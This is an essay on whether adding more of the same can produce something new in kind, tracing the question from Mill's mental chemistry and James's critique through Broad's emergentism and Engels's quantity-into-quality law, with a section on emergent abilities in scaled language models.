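# Can more of the same produce something new in kind? The debate from Mill's mental chemistry to large language models

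## What the question asks and what "new in kind" can mean

The question is whether adding more of the same to a system of many similar parts can produce something new in kind. The system could be a lump of metal, a brain or a computer program that has learned from text. People disagree about whether such a system, as it grows, only gets better at what it already did or can come to do things that no smaller version did at all. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill raised a related question in 1843, when he compared the mind to chemistry. In the twentieth century, psychologists who worked with apes and monkeys returned to the question by considering brain size, and since about 2020 the argument has mostly been about artificial intelligence.

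A gold nugget shines, although it consists only of gold atoms and a single gold atom does not shine. The appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack is usually called emergence. How many atoms it takes is hard to settle. In a long survey, the physicist Ross McKenzie adds the example of niobium, a metal that can carry current without resistance in bulk but not as a cluster of a few atoms (McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*). He also reports a stricter view, on which emergent properties are properly defined only for infinitely many particles. Taken literally, this view excludes every real nugget, because each has a finite number of atoms.

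### Four separate claims

Someone who calls a property "emergent" or "new in kind" may mean any of four things, and often means several at once:

1. Novelty: the whole has a property that none of its parts has.
2. Unpredictability: nobody could have foreseen the property from the parts, or from smaller versions of the system.
3. Abruptness: the property appears suddenly as some quantity grows.
4. New mechanism: the larger system works in a different way from the smaller one.

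McKenzie defines emergence by novelty alone. Volume, mass and electric charge don't qualify, since the value for the whole is the sum of the values for the parts. Almost every other property does, so the definition is too broad. The philosopher David Chalmers objects in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) that it gives file cabinets and decks of cards plenty of emergent properties. He is right that this sort of novelty is easy to find. For example, a deck can be in or out of order, which no single card can be, and nobody has needed a theory to explain this.

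Something new in kind can still be predictable. In a Bose–Einstein condensate, a great many atoms share one quantum state. Theorists predicted that this state of matter could occur in dilute gases before anyone had made one. Experimenters discovered superconductivity before theorists could explain it, but the explanation did not change the metal. For this reason the philosopher Max Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, denies that whether a property is emergent depends on which theories scientists accept at the time.

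Predicting a whole from its parts also differs from predicting it from smaller versions. Someone who cannot calculate the colour of a nugget from the physics of one atom might still forecast it well from a series of ever larger grains. A physicist with a good theory might also calculate a threshold that no measurements of small samples would have suggested.

An abrupt change can be entirely predictable. If someone puts a hundred-gram weight in one pan of a crude balance and drops one-gram coins into the other, the weighted pan stays down for the first hundred coins and rises at the 101st. Anyone can predict this by counting the coins, and the balance works on the same principle throughout.

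An abrupt change also doesn't have to produce anything new. When water boils, its density drops suddenly and by a large factor, but McKenzie counts the difference between liquid and vapour as one of degree, because a route through high pressure and temperature connects them, and every property changes smoothly along it. Kistler finds a qualitative difference in the same sort of substance. They disagree less than it seems, because McKenzie is comparing liquid with vapour, while Kistler is mainly comparing temperatures at which the substance can boil with higher temperatures at which no pressure will liquefy it. Glass is the opposite case. McKenzie counts it as something new, even though the melt stiffens gradually as it cools and there is no sharp point at which it becomes glass.

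A new mechanism can also come in gradually. Suppose a child adds by counting on her fingers and, two years later, simply remembers that seven and five make twelve. In between, she counts some sums and remembers others, and the share she remembers slowly grows. Her average time per sum falls a little each month, so a graph of her speed would show only steady improvement, although by the end she is doing something different. Finding out whether the mechanism has changed requires looking at how she gets her answers, because the graph doesn't show that.

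### Kind and degree

In this report, two systems differ in kind if one has a mechanism or ability that the other lacks, and in degree if both have it but one has more of it.

The word "altogether" matters because someone can score zero on a hard test and still have a little of the ability it tests. A person who cannot read the bottom line of an optician's chart, for example, scores zero on that line but is not blind. Critics of claimed differences in kind often make this objection.

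Formal tests for a difference in kind have turned out to be hard to write. Kistler starts with a woman who weighs 70 kilograms, though no proper part of her does. Her weight is new under the novelty definition, but it plainly isn't new in kind. One repair, which he takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, is to remove a part and see what happens. Removing a stone from a heap leaves a slightly lighter heap, while removing one from an arch makes the arch fall down. The test works for arches but fails for quartz, which stays transparent when it loses a few molecules even though no molecule is transparent.

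Kistler's next thought is to look at the mathematical form of the law that links parts to whole. If the parts simply add up, the result differs only in degree. But the failure of addition is not enough for a difference in kind either, as his own counterexample makes clear. On the Weber–Fechner law, an old rule of thumb in the psychology of perception, the strength S of a sensation depends on the intensity I of the stimulus by

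S = k log I,

where k is a constant. Double the light and the sensation grows by k log 2. That is not addition, and all the observer notices is a brighter light.

Kistler therefore also requires a change of shape. The wavelengths of visible light lie along a line, from about 400 to 700 nanometres. The colours people perceive form a ring, in which violet and red, the two ends of the line, sit near each other and look alike. Turning a line into a closed ring requires joining its ends, and Kistler treats the need for such a join as a rigorous mark of qualitative difference. He concedes that this requirement is too strict for some physical cases and allows "other mathematical criteria", but he doesn't give a full list. His attempt is serious but still leaves a good deal to judgement.

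### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers divide emergence by asking whether the property of the whole follows from the parts and the laws that govern them.

A strongly emergent phenomenon does not follow from the lower-level facts, even in principle. Chalmers argues that if anything is strongly emergent from physics, the laws of physics are incomplete and nature needs further basic laws. He thinks there is exactly one clear case, conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* draws a similar line, based on whether a kind of emergence is compatible with physicalism, the thesis that physical facts fix all the others. Mark Bedau, a philosopher who has written about artificial life, describes strong emergence as a whole acting on its own parts with powers that do not come from those parts, and he calls this "uncomfortably like magic" (Bedau (1997), in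 *Weak Emergence*).

Weak emergence is the modest alternative, in which the property follows from the parts and their interactions, but in practice nobody can foresee it without observing or simulating the whole. Bedau gives a more exact definition for a system with small-scale parts and a rule that fixes how their states change from moment to moment. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions "but only by simulation", that is, by applying the rule repeatedly.

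His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. The whole rule is that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, throws off debris in all directions and looks as though it might grow for ever. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it does is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. The number of living cells is additive, like the weight of a heap, so this is also a case of unpredictability with very little novelty.

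Bedau argues that even a being with unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, though she would reach the answer sooner. A mathematical result about Life supports him. Conway proved that suitable patterns can work as logic gates, and that enough gates together make a universal computer. It follows from a theorem about computers that no general procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise. Chalmers's definition is looser and more psychological. He calls a property weakly emergent if it is unexpected, given the principles at the lower level. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks that the need to simulate is not enough. She adds that the large-scale states must be compressible, which roughly means that they can be captured by a description much shorter than a full inventory of the parts.

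Every pattern in the Game of Life runs on the same rule, so there is only one mechanism at the level of cells. At the level of logic gates, though, some patterns contain a working computer and most do not. Two people who disagree about whether a larger system has a "new mechanism" can therefore both be right, if one means the cells and the other means the gates.

### Language models, scale and loss

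A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of parameters, and no programmer chooses their values by hand. In training, the developers' software runs the model on existing text, compares its probabilities with the word that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable given the same text. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

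The scale of such a model can mean its number of parameters, the amount of its training data or the amount of computation used to train it. These need not increase together, so "a larger model" can be ambiguous.

Loss is the average error of the model's predictions. For a text of N words, in which the model gave probability pᵢ to the word that really came at place i, the usual formula is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

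A model that gave every correct word a probability of one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3. The loss would be about 0.69 at a probability of one half, and zero at certainty. Loss has tended to fall smoothly as developers have increased scale.

Most users care about whether a model can translate a letter or solve an equation, not about its loss. Researchers test such abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a metric, the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. Suppose the task is 47 + 85 and the model answers 131 instead of 132. It scores zero under exact match, a metric that gives credit only for a perfect answer, but two out of three under a metric that gives credit for each correct digit.

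The dispute in machine learning is about how scores on particular tasks can behave while loss, an average over all kinds of text, declines evenly. Jason Wei and colleagues gave the dispute its vocabulary in 2022, when they defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. An ability could meet that definition even if the larger model worked in the same way as the smaller ones. Strong emergence has little bearing on the dispute, because a model's output follows by arithmetic from its parameters and its input (plus a random draw, if the developers want variety). Chalmers long ago listed the behaviour of simpler neural networks among the things that can in principle be deduced from the low-level facts.

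### Combining parts and adding more of them

The phrase "more than the sum of its parts" tends to blur the difference between putting different things together and adding more of the same thing.

Mill's examples combine different things. In the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, he separates cases in which the joint effect of several causes equals the sum of their separate effects, as with forces in mechanics, from cases in which it does not. Hydrogen and oxygen make water, which resembles neither, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. His mental chemistry, the doctrine that simple ideas can generate a complex idea in which they can no longer be found, follows the same model. The American psychologist Henry Nissen, by contrast, asked what a larger brain does for an animal, and the argument over language models is also about quantity.

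Evidence that combining different things produces something new does not show, without further argument, that adding more of the same does too. Hydrogen and oxygen make water, but we can't infer from this what happens when we add more hydrogen to hydrogen. Usually we just get more hydrogen, although a large enough amount becomes a star under its own gravity.

Arrangement complicates the contrast. Diamond and graphite both consist of carbon, but diamond is hard and clear while graphite is soft and black because their atoms are arranged differently. A larger lump of graphite is still graphite. Yet adding parts often makes new arrangements possible. Nobody can build an arch from a single stone, but a cartload can make an arch or just a heap. So when a large system does something that a small one could not, the extra parts may have been necessary for an arrangement that produced the new ability.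 Comparing sizes alone will not separate the effect of size from the effect of arrangement.

Mill also accepted a case in which a difference of degree produces a difference in kind. In the chapter on the laws of mind in *A System of Logic*, a few pages after discussing mental chemistry, he agrees with James Martineau's suggestion that differences in the intensity of people's sensations can produce different types of mind. On this view, vivid sensations lead to a love of beauty and natural history, and duller ones to a taste for abstract truth. But this effect depends on the strength of sensations, so it differs from mental chemistry, which is about how ideas fuse.

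## Mill's mental chemistry: how simple ideas generate complex ones

John Stuart Mill developed his mental chemistry as a correction to the theory of his father, James Mill. In 1829 James Mill published the *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*, a full statement of associationism, the doctrine that mental life consists of simple elements and the links between them. The elements are sensations and the fainter copies they leave behind, which he called ideas. When sensations occur together, their ideas become linked, so that one brings the other to mind. The link grows stronger with repetition and with the vividness of the sensations. For example, a child who often hears the word "mamma" while looking at a particular woman comes to think of the word whenever he sees her.

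On this theory a complex idea is the sum of its parts. The ideas of brick and mortar, together with ideas of position and quantity, make up the idea of a wall. Planks, rafters and nails make a floor in the same way, glass and wood make a window, and all of these go into the idea of a house. James Mill extends the account through furniture and merchandise to "the idea called Every Thing".

One difficulty is that people can think of a house without noticing any nails. James Mill's answer is that ideas that have occurred together often enough seem to run into one another and look like a single idea. He compares them to a wheel painted with the seven colours of the spectrum, which looks white when it spins fast. The idea of weight seems simple in the same way, though he finds resistance, muscular effort, will and direction in it. He thinks the parts are all still there and a good enough metaphysician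 can pick them out. His son, John Stuart Mill, kept the wheel comparison but rejected the claim that the parts are still there.

### When causes add up and when they don't

The distinction behind the correction came out of a dispute about how to study government. As Mori (2018) recounts in *Origin of 'Emergence' (2)*, the historian Thomas Macaulay treated politics like chemistry, in which one has to experiment, while James Mill treated it like geometry, in which one deduces everything from a few principles. John Stuart Mill decided that both were wrong. While thinking this over, he noticed that one can add up forces in mechanics but not substances in chemistry.

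Mill set out the result in *Of the Composition of Causes*. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Causes also have their full effect when they cancel out, as when a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it and the water level stays the same. In chemistry, however, most of the laws that applied to the separate ingredients no longer apply to the compound, and others replace them. Mill calls these replacements heteropathic laws, meaning that nobody can derive them by adding up the laws of the separate causes.

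New laws don't replace all the old ones. A compound still weighs as much as its elements did, and a living body still obeys mechanics. Heteropathic laws can also add up with one another. A physiologist might therefore deduce complicated facts about an animal from simple laws of life, even though nobody could deduce those simple laws from the chemistry of its tissues. Mill argues, for example, that no knowledge of the gelatine, fibrin and similar substances in a tongue would let anyone predict that it can taste.

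Mill therefore asserted strong emergence for living things, but he was less sure about chemistry. Chemists could not foresee what a new combination would do, "at least in the present state of our knowledge", but he hoped they would find general rules connecting the properties of a compound with those of its elements. John Dalton's law of definite proportions already did this for the quantities involved. George Henry Lewes and C. D. Broad later made heteropathic laws the starting point of a general theory of emergence.

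### Why simple ideas "generate" the complex one

In the sixth book of the *System of Logic*, Mill applies the distinction to the mind, where some effects add up and others resemble chemical combination. When impressions have occurred together so often that each instantly calls up the ideas of the whole group, those ideas sometimes "melt and coalesce into one another". Mill compares this to a spinning wheel of seven colours that looks white. He says the colours generate white when they follow each other rapidly, but they are not themselves white. In the same way, a complex idea that seems simple results from simple ideas but does not consist of them.

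Mill's test is whether we can find the parts of an idea by looking into our own minds. The idea of an orange consists of a colour, a shape, a taste and a smell, because anyone who thinks of an orange can find all of these in the idea. Mill believes that the idea of extension, of things taking up space, comes from feelings of resistance in our muscles, yet nobody finds those feelings in it. So he counts the idea of an orange as a sum of its parts and the idea of extension as a product of mental chemistry.

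If simple ideas compose a complex one, careful introspection ought to reveal them, and failing to find them would be a strong objection. But that failure proves very little if the simple ideas only generate the complex one, because a feeling may be quite unlike the feelings that produced it, as water is unlike hydrogen. Mill can therefore maintain that ideas such as extension develop from experience, while giving up his father's claim that the simpler ideas are still present in them.

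Mill saw that this protection could easily go too far. If failing to find simpler ideas in a feeling is no evidence that they didn't produce it, an associationist can claim that any feeling came from any others. David Hartley, an eighteenth-century associationist, and James Mill had argued that belief, moral feeling and the rest of the mind arise from simple sensations by this sort of chemistry. Mill replied that at best they had shown that certain ideas were present whenever the feeling occurred. This is reasoning by what he called the Method of Agreement, which cannot prove causation. The Method of Difference is stronger because it compares cases that are alike except for the suspected cause. To find out whether disgust generates moral disapproval, one would attach disgusting ideas to an action that somebody regards with indifference and see whether he comes to disapprove of it. Mill thought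 a positive result extremely probable, but nobody had done the experiments precisely enough to settle the matter.

Even if an experiment succeeded, we would not know from it how the new feeling behaves. Someone who knows all about oxygen and sulphur still has to study sulphuric acid to find out what it does. So psychologists have to observe which beliefs lead to which others, and what people come to desire, however belief and desire originate. Mori highlights a passage where Mill points out that a chemist can break up a compound and recover its ingredients. Nobody can turn the idea of extension back into muscular feelings, so psychologists must instead combine simple feelings and see what they produce.

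The example of extension is shaky, because doubt about which simple ideas produce it also casts doubt on the claim that they have fused. Mill says that others had "conclusively shown" that the idea originates in the muscles. But the philosopher Alexander Bain, a fellow associationist, was already qualifying this account in his notes to the 1869 edition of James Mill's book. James Mill had held that the eye gives us only colour, and Bain pointed out that we also get visible form and size through the movements of the eyes.

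### James's objection

The best-known attack on the doctrine came from the American psychologist William James, who argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that feelings cannot combine by themselves. James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand, and however hard each thinks of his word, none of them is thinking of the sentence. In the same way, a hundred feelings remain a hundred separate feelings, and if a feeling of the whole group appears, it is an additional feeling, the hundred-and-first.

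James supports this with the general claim that things combine only by acting together on something else. Muscle fibres can pull together because they share a tendon. If they were cut loose from it, they could contract as hard as before but would move nothing. In water, he says, the hydrogen and oxygen atoms have merely taken up new positions, and the "new properties" are the effects the atoms now have on our skin and on other substances.

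He also has an argument that applies only to the mind. A feeling is just what it feels like, whereas a pile of stones can look like one thing from a distance and still be many. So if a feeling does not feel like a thousand smaller ones, it makes no sense to say that it is a thousand smaller ones.

The weakest part of James's argument is his claim about water. Water freezes and boils even when nobody touches it. James could reply that each molecule acts on its neighbours, which are external to it, but then a large enough collection of molecules is its own medium and needs nothing outside it. Chemists have also learned since his time that electrons shift when atoms bond, so bonding changes more than the atoms' positions. This doesn't rescue mental chemistry, however, because associationists have no account of what happens to ideas that is comparable to the chemist's account of electrons.

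The argument from how feelings feel is much better, and it counts heavily against James Mill, who held that an apparently simple idea is really many ideas. It mostly doesn't apply to his son, John Stuart Mill, who had denied that white is the seven colours. William James concedes in a footnote that a higher state may emerge when lower ones come together, and insists only that it would be something new, which the younger Mill also believed.

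Mill and James differ over where the fusion takes place. In the *Logic*, Mill writes as though the ideas themselves fuse in the mind. James points out that nobody can make yellow by calling up a feeling of red and a feeling of green. Red and green light falling together on the eye do produce yellow, but he thinks this is because they set off a third kind of process in the nerves, and no feeling of red or green occurs. He also asks why cutting the pathways between parts of the brain should break up a person's consciousness if feelings fuse by themselves.

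Mill had conceded much of this long before 1890. His 1865 book on the philosopher William Hamilton explains why the wheel looks white, and he quoted the passage in his notes to the 1869 edition of the *Analysis*. A lighted torch waved about looks like a ribbon of light because the sensation outlasts its cause. On the wheel, seven such effects overlap. Mill concludes that the nervous processes that usually cause the seven feelings of colour still take place, but together they cause a different feeling, and the seven are not present even in latent form. He still calls this mental chemistry, though the ingredients are now processes in the nerves rather than simple ideas. James cites the same chapter, but for another purpose.

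James had trouble meeting his own requirement too. If something has to register the parts together, he should be able to say what it is. A single master cell would do, but anatomists had found none. The whole brain is itself a collection of molecules, so it raises the same problem. A soul would avoid the difficulty, and James calls it the option with the least logical resistance, but he does without it. He says only that each thought corresponds to everything the brain is doing at that moment. This modest position leaves the unity of a thought unexplained, as Mill's account had.

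In a later lecture, *The Compounding of Consciousness*, James restated the objection by saying that awareness of the alphabet is a twenty-seventh fact beside the twenty-six awarenesses of single letters. He added that he had held this view rigorously for many years, but by then he was moving away from it. In a passage in *Introduction to William James*, he argues that the contents of a moment's experience "overlap each other with their being", with no sharp boundaries between them. Feelings that overlap this way are not shut off from one another as the twelve men are.

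### Wundt and the Gestalt psychologists

Two German schools also denied that a mental whole is the sum of its parts, for different reasons. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded a psychology laboratory at Leipzig, called his principle creative synthesis: elements make possible a new mental content that they do not contain. In a passage that Merz (1906) quotes, Wundt recalled that he first came to the idea while studying how we perceive space, which was also Mill's favourite case. Wundt thought that the principle applied throughout the mind and appeared most clearly in a work of art or a chain of reasoning.

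So far this resembles Mill's view, and James lists the two together in his later lecture. But Wundt puts much more weight on activity. In the chapter on attention and thinking in *Outlines of Psychology*, he classes association and fusion as passive experiences because they lack the feeling of activity that goes with willing and attending. Mill's ideas melt together through repetition, whatever the person wants, whereas the person takes an active part in Wundt's higher combinations. Merz describes Wundt's principle as one of growth, which keeps producing more, rather than mere rearrangement. It is doubtful whether it explains more than Mill's. The word "creative" marks the result as new, and the feeling of effort shows that the person was involved, but we can't predict the result from either.

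The Gestalt psychologists, who included Max Wertheimer, Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka, went further and rejected the elements. They started from an observation that the Austrian philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels published in 1890. When a pianist plays a melody in another key, we hear the same melody even though every note may be different, but the melody is lost if she plays the original notes in another order. Ehrenfels concluded that the form is something added to the notes. The Gestalt psychologists replied that we hear the melody from the start, rather than hearing separate notes and then adding a form, and that how each note sounds depends on its place in the melody.

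Koffka's grey ring is a visual example of the same point. An evenly grey ring lies half on a white background and half on a black one, and it looks more or less the same grey all the way round. When a thin thread is laid across the ring where the backgrounds meet, one half looks clearly lighter than the other. The paper and the light reaching the eye have hardly changed, but the ring now looks like two things. This is hard to reconcile with Mill's theory, in which the elements are fixed first and the whole comes afterwards. Separate processes may still exist earlier on, in the eye, where each patch of light arrives at its own place.

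Mill had come close to the problem of form himself. In his 1869 notes, he remarked that one triangle reminds us of another even though we may have seen the same sides and angles in other figures. He attributed the resemblance to "the manner in which the parts are put together", but did not conclude that starting from the parts was a mistake.

### What the chemical analogy explains

Many chemical products do not resemble their ingredients. By analogy, an idea that seems simple and unlike any sensation could still have come from sensations, so people were wrong to rule this out on those grounds. The analogy also gives a sensible reason to study beliefs and desires directly, without waiting for a theory of their origin.

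Mental chemistry does not explain how ideas fuse, or why some fuse and others don't. A chemist can prepare hydrogen by itself, weigh it, combine it with oxygen in a fixed proportion and get it back again. No psychologist has isolated a pure sensation of redness in this way. James doubted that anyone had ever had a simple sensation by itself, and if he was right, the supposed ingredients are products of analysis. Mill can say after the event that the idea of extension is a chemical case and the idea of an orange is not, but he gives no rule for predicting which ideas will fuse. To that extent, "mental chemistry" is a name for the cases in which introspection finds no parts in an idea that, according to the theory, was formed from several. The name has lasted anyway, and the psychologist Duane Rumbaugh still drew on Mill when he wrote about untrained behaviour in apes.

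### How far Mill's argument reaches towards quantity

Mill's cases mostly join unlike things, but quantity enters mental chemistry through repetition. Ideas fuse only after impressions have occurred together very often, though Mill adds that greater intensity can substitute for greater frequency. If he is right, a gradual increase in either can produce an idea of a new kind. But he does not say how much repetition it takes, or whether the change is sudden. Repetition also cannot be enough, since someone who has eaten oranges for forty years can still tell the taste from the colour.

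He comes closer to the general question at the end of *Of the Composition of Causes*, where he attacks the supposed axiom that effects are proportional to their causes. The axiom holds when a force of two hundredweight raises two equal bodies up a slope where one hundredweight raises one, because the larger force contains two smaller ones that could have done the work separately. But he argues that it can fail even when the causes are all of the same sort, where they should be most likely to add up. In his hypothetical example, a certain quantity of heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. Only the amount of heat changes, but the three effects differ in kind, so no ratio holds between them.

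So Mill did accept that more of the same can produce something new in kind. The figures are only a supposition, but heat does expand some bodies and then melt them. The example is limited, however, because the heat increases while the amount of matter stays the same, and what the body is made of determines when it melts. Giving an animal a larger brain resembles adding more lead to a lump of lead rather than heating it.

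James opposed mental chemistry, but he agreed with Mill that a cause may have no effect at all until it reaches a certain quantity. He used this remark, from Mill's book on Hamilton, to answer the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who had argued that we must hear each wave a little to hear the roar of the sea, since a hundred thousand nothings cannot make something. James added his own examples. If someone blows harder into a tube, the note gets louder until it suddenly jumps to the higher octave. A gas flame broadens as the supply increases, then shoots up into a ragged streamer and hisses. A frog's muscle twitches at each electric shock, but when the shocks come fast enough, it stays contracted.

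Herbert Spencer gives the nearest case in the mind itself, and James quotes him at length to refute him. We hear identical taps as separate noises up to about sixteen a second. Above that rate we hear a continuous tone, and its pitch rises as the taps get faster. Spencer took this as evidence that the mind builds its sensations out of one kind of unit. James replied that the taps could just as well merge in the nerves, before any feeling arises, and Spencer had no experiment to rule this out. On either account, speeding up the taps produces a different kind of sensation.

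Mill thought that this happens only sometimes when similar things accumulate. As Mori notes, he allowed chemical laws within a single mind but held that causes add up in society. In Mill's view, people do not become a different substance when they come together, as hydrogen and oxygen do, and the laws of a crowd follow from the laws of the individuals in it. He gives no general reason why heat should cross a threshold and a crowd should not. By his own rules of method, an increase in quantity may or may not bring new laws, and one has to find out by trying.

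## Emergentism after Mill: laws that cannot be deduced from the parts

Mill used heteropathic laws to make a point about method, that an investigator has to find out which effects add up and which don't. Over the next eighty years, several British writers built a doctrine about nature, emergentism, on this point. They held that matter forms a series of levels, usually the physical, the chemical, the living and the mental, and that some laws at each level don't follow from the laws of the levels below. Emergentism is a claim of strong emergence. Of the four claims that "new in kind" can cover, it requires novelty and unpredictability, but the new properties don't have to appear suddenly.

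George Henry Lewes, a critic and writer on science, supplied the vocabulary in *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). He called an effect a resultant if one can trace it to the sum or difference of its causes, and an emergent if one can't. He thought, for example, that nobody could predict nitric acid from nitrogen and oxygen before doing the experiment. But Lewes also hoped that a mathematical formula might one day describe how water forms, and he meant to call water an emergent only until then. Later emergentists used the word for effects that they thought nature itself made impossible to deduce, however much people learned.

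Samuel Alexander, a philosopher at Manchester, built a system on such gaps in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920). In the introduction, which Against Professional Philosophy's *Real Philosophy Re-Discovered 6* (2016) reprints, he sets out to place minds in an order that begins with events in space and time and ends with God. At each step, a new quality appears when things of a lower level form a suitably complex arrangement. Alexander gave no reason why a particular arrangement should have a particular quality. He wrote that we must accept it with "natural piety", a phrase he took from Wordsworth.

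In *Emergent Evolution* (1923), the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan presented the levels as stages in a history, with life developing from chemical processes and mind from life. He rejected any special vital ingredient, and advised anyone who met an emergent to "consider and bow the head". He believed that God directs the whole process, but offered this as a personal creed to supplement the science.

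Critics saw such remarks as an excuse for not thinking further. That is a little unfair, because every explanation stops somewhere. Newton, for example, could not say why masses attract each other. But the emergentists proposed to stop at chemical bonding and the workings of cells, which other people were already investigating.

### Broad's definition

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the doctrine its most careful form in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. The argument of Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of that book, starts from the fact that different kinds of thing behave differently. Broad considers three explanations:

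1. A special component. Living things might contain an ingredient that dead things lack. The biologist Hans Driesch believed in one and called it an entelechy. Broad objects that nobody has ever isolated an entelechy, or moved one from a living man into a corpse to see what happens.
2. Mechanism. The behaviour of the whole follows, at least in theory, from the way its parts behave alone or in simpler wholes. Someone who has never seen a clock can work out what it will do from a description of its springs and wheels, because they obey the same laws outside clocks.
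3. Emergence. There is no special ingredient, but the deduction is impossible as well.

He then defines the third option precisely, using wholes made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R. If every such whole has a certain property, that property is emergent when nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes".

Without the phrase about other wholes, the definition would cover almost everything. Broad shows this with two taps that fill a tank. Even if we have measured how much water each delivers alone, it does not follow that together they deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, each may run more slowly, and if one is hot and the other cold, the volume changes on mixing. Even in mechanics, nobody can learn how two forces combine by studying each separately. A prediction about a whole always needs a further premise,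 a law of composition, and people learn such laws by observing wholes. In mechanics, one simple law applies so widely that we forget we are using it.

Emergence therefore depends on how general a law of composition is. In 1925 chemists had no general law from which to deduce the properties of silver chloride, Broad's main chemical example. Studying silver, chlorine and the other compounds of each was not enough, so they had to examine silver chloride itself. As far as anyone knew, the law connecting it with its elements applied to that substance alone. Yet the same atoms in the same arrangement always produce the same substance, so its parts fully determine its properties, even if nobody can deduce them.

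Broad calls a law of this kind trans-ordinal because it links one level, or order, with the next. Not every feature of a higher level needs one. He suggests that the power to reproduce might be a basic feature of living things, and so need such a law, while much of the heart's beating might follow from ordinary chemistry and mechanics. Mass needs no such law either, since a living body has it just as a stone does. Nobody can predict the first case of a feature that depends on a trans-ordinal law, but once somebody has discovered the law, it is as useful for prediction as any other.

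### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

A mechanist could reply that we fail to deduce the properties of silver chloride only because the mathematics is hard and atoms are small. To remove both obstacles, Broad imagines a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees atoms as easily as we see haystacks. The archangel can deduce silver chloride's properties without a sample if chemistry is mechanistic, but needs one, as we do, if chemistry is emergent. The thought experiment also distinguishes Broad's doctrine from weak emergence, since the archangel can simulate the Game of Life for as many steps as he likes.

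Broad then supposes, for the sake of argument, that chemistry is mechanistic, and asks what the archangel could know about ammonia. He could deduce that it has three hydrogen atoms to one of nitrogen and dissolves readily in water, and he could follow its effects on the lining of the nose and the nerve behind it. But he could not know what ammonia smells like, or even that it smells at all, unless somebody told him or he smelled it himself. Broad concludes that the laws connecting particles with smells, colours and other felt qualities are emergent, whether or not chemistry is mechanistic.

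He is much more confident that the smell of ammonia is emergent than that the properties of silver chloride are. He admits that apparent emergence in chemistry and life might always be due to our ignorance of fine structure or our weakness at mathematics. He claims only that emergence is possible there and that scientists can do their work without denying it, as chemists had long done. But he thinks he has proved that smell is emergent. The two arguments need separate treatment because a chemist can undermine the first in the laboratory, while it is hard to see what experiment would undermine the second.

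### Hegel and Engels on quantity and quality

Broad's definition concerns parts and their arrangement. He refers to number only indirectly, when he says he knows no reason why unpredictable behaviour should not appear "at certain levels of complexity". A separate tradition started from quantity.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel described what he called a nodal line in the *Science of Logic*, which he began to publish in 1812. A quantity can change for some time while the thing stays what it is, but at a certain point, called a node, the thing turns into something else. Water, for example, stays liquid as it cools and then freezes, rather than thickening slowly. Hegel thought the pattern was general and found it in music, chemistry and morals.

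Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, made this a law of nature, the transformation of quantity into quality. His standard example in *Anti-Dühring* (1878) is water, which at normal pressure turns to ice at 0 degrees and to steam at 100. This example has the same limitation as Mill's heated body, because the heat increases but not the amount of water. Two of Engels's other examples do involve adding more of the same.

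One of Engels's examples is a family of acids, starting with formic acid and acetic acid, in which each member has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the last. Engels counts each as a qualitatively different substance. But their boiling points rise fairly steadily, from 100 degrees for formic acid to 118 for acetic acid and about 140 for the next, so by that measure the acids differ only in degree.

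The other case is Napoleon's comparison of disciplined French cavalry with the Mamelukes, who were better riders and fighters but had no discipline. Two Mamelukes could beat three Frenchmen, a hundred of each were evenly matched, and a thousand Frenchmen always beat fifteen hundred Mamelukes. This is a much better example, since adding more of the same reverses the result. Discipline, which is a form of arrangement, explains the reversal. Drill has more effect in large groups, but the Mamelukes had large numbers too and gained far less from them.

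Engels thus adds two things that Broad leaves out, a quantity that varies and a point at which the change occurs. His law is still no easier to test than Broad's definition, because it does not specify which quantity matters, where the node lies or what counts as a new quality. Eugen Dühring, the target of Engels's book, had already called the idea hazy, and Karl Popper complained in *What Is Dialectic?* (1940) that a follower of dialectic, the wider method to which the law belongs, can fit any development into it. The complaint is fair. A defender can count water boiling at 100 degrees as confirmation, and if glass softens gradually with no node, can say that this quantity was the wrong one or that the node lies further on. The law also doesn't help anyone find the boiling point of water, which they have to measure or work out from a theory of water.

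### Integrative levels

In the 1920s, followers of the Soviet philosopher Abram Deborin argued against "mechanists" that each stage in the development of matter has its own character. British and American biologists developed a similar view, which they called integrative levels. The biochemist Joseph Needham, who drew openly on Marxism, gave a lecture with that title in 1937, and the biologist Alex Novikoff set out the idea in the journal *Science* in 1945. Novikoff held that biologists need the laws of the lower level to understand the higher one, but cannot predict the higher level's special features from those laws. He thought it equally wrong to reduce organisms to chemistry and to read human motives into animals.

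This was useful advice for planning research, and psychologists who compared species took it up. According to Greenberg's *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1995), the American psychologist T. C. Schneirla ranked animals by the flexibility of their behaviour, which he connected with the growing complexity and organisation of the nervous system. He and Ethel Tobach distinguished five levels, with all primates at the top. Greenberg proposes splitting the top level into three, for primates that don't use language, apes that do, and human beings.

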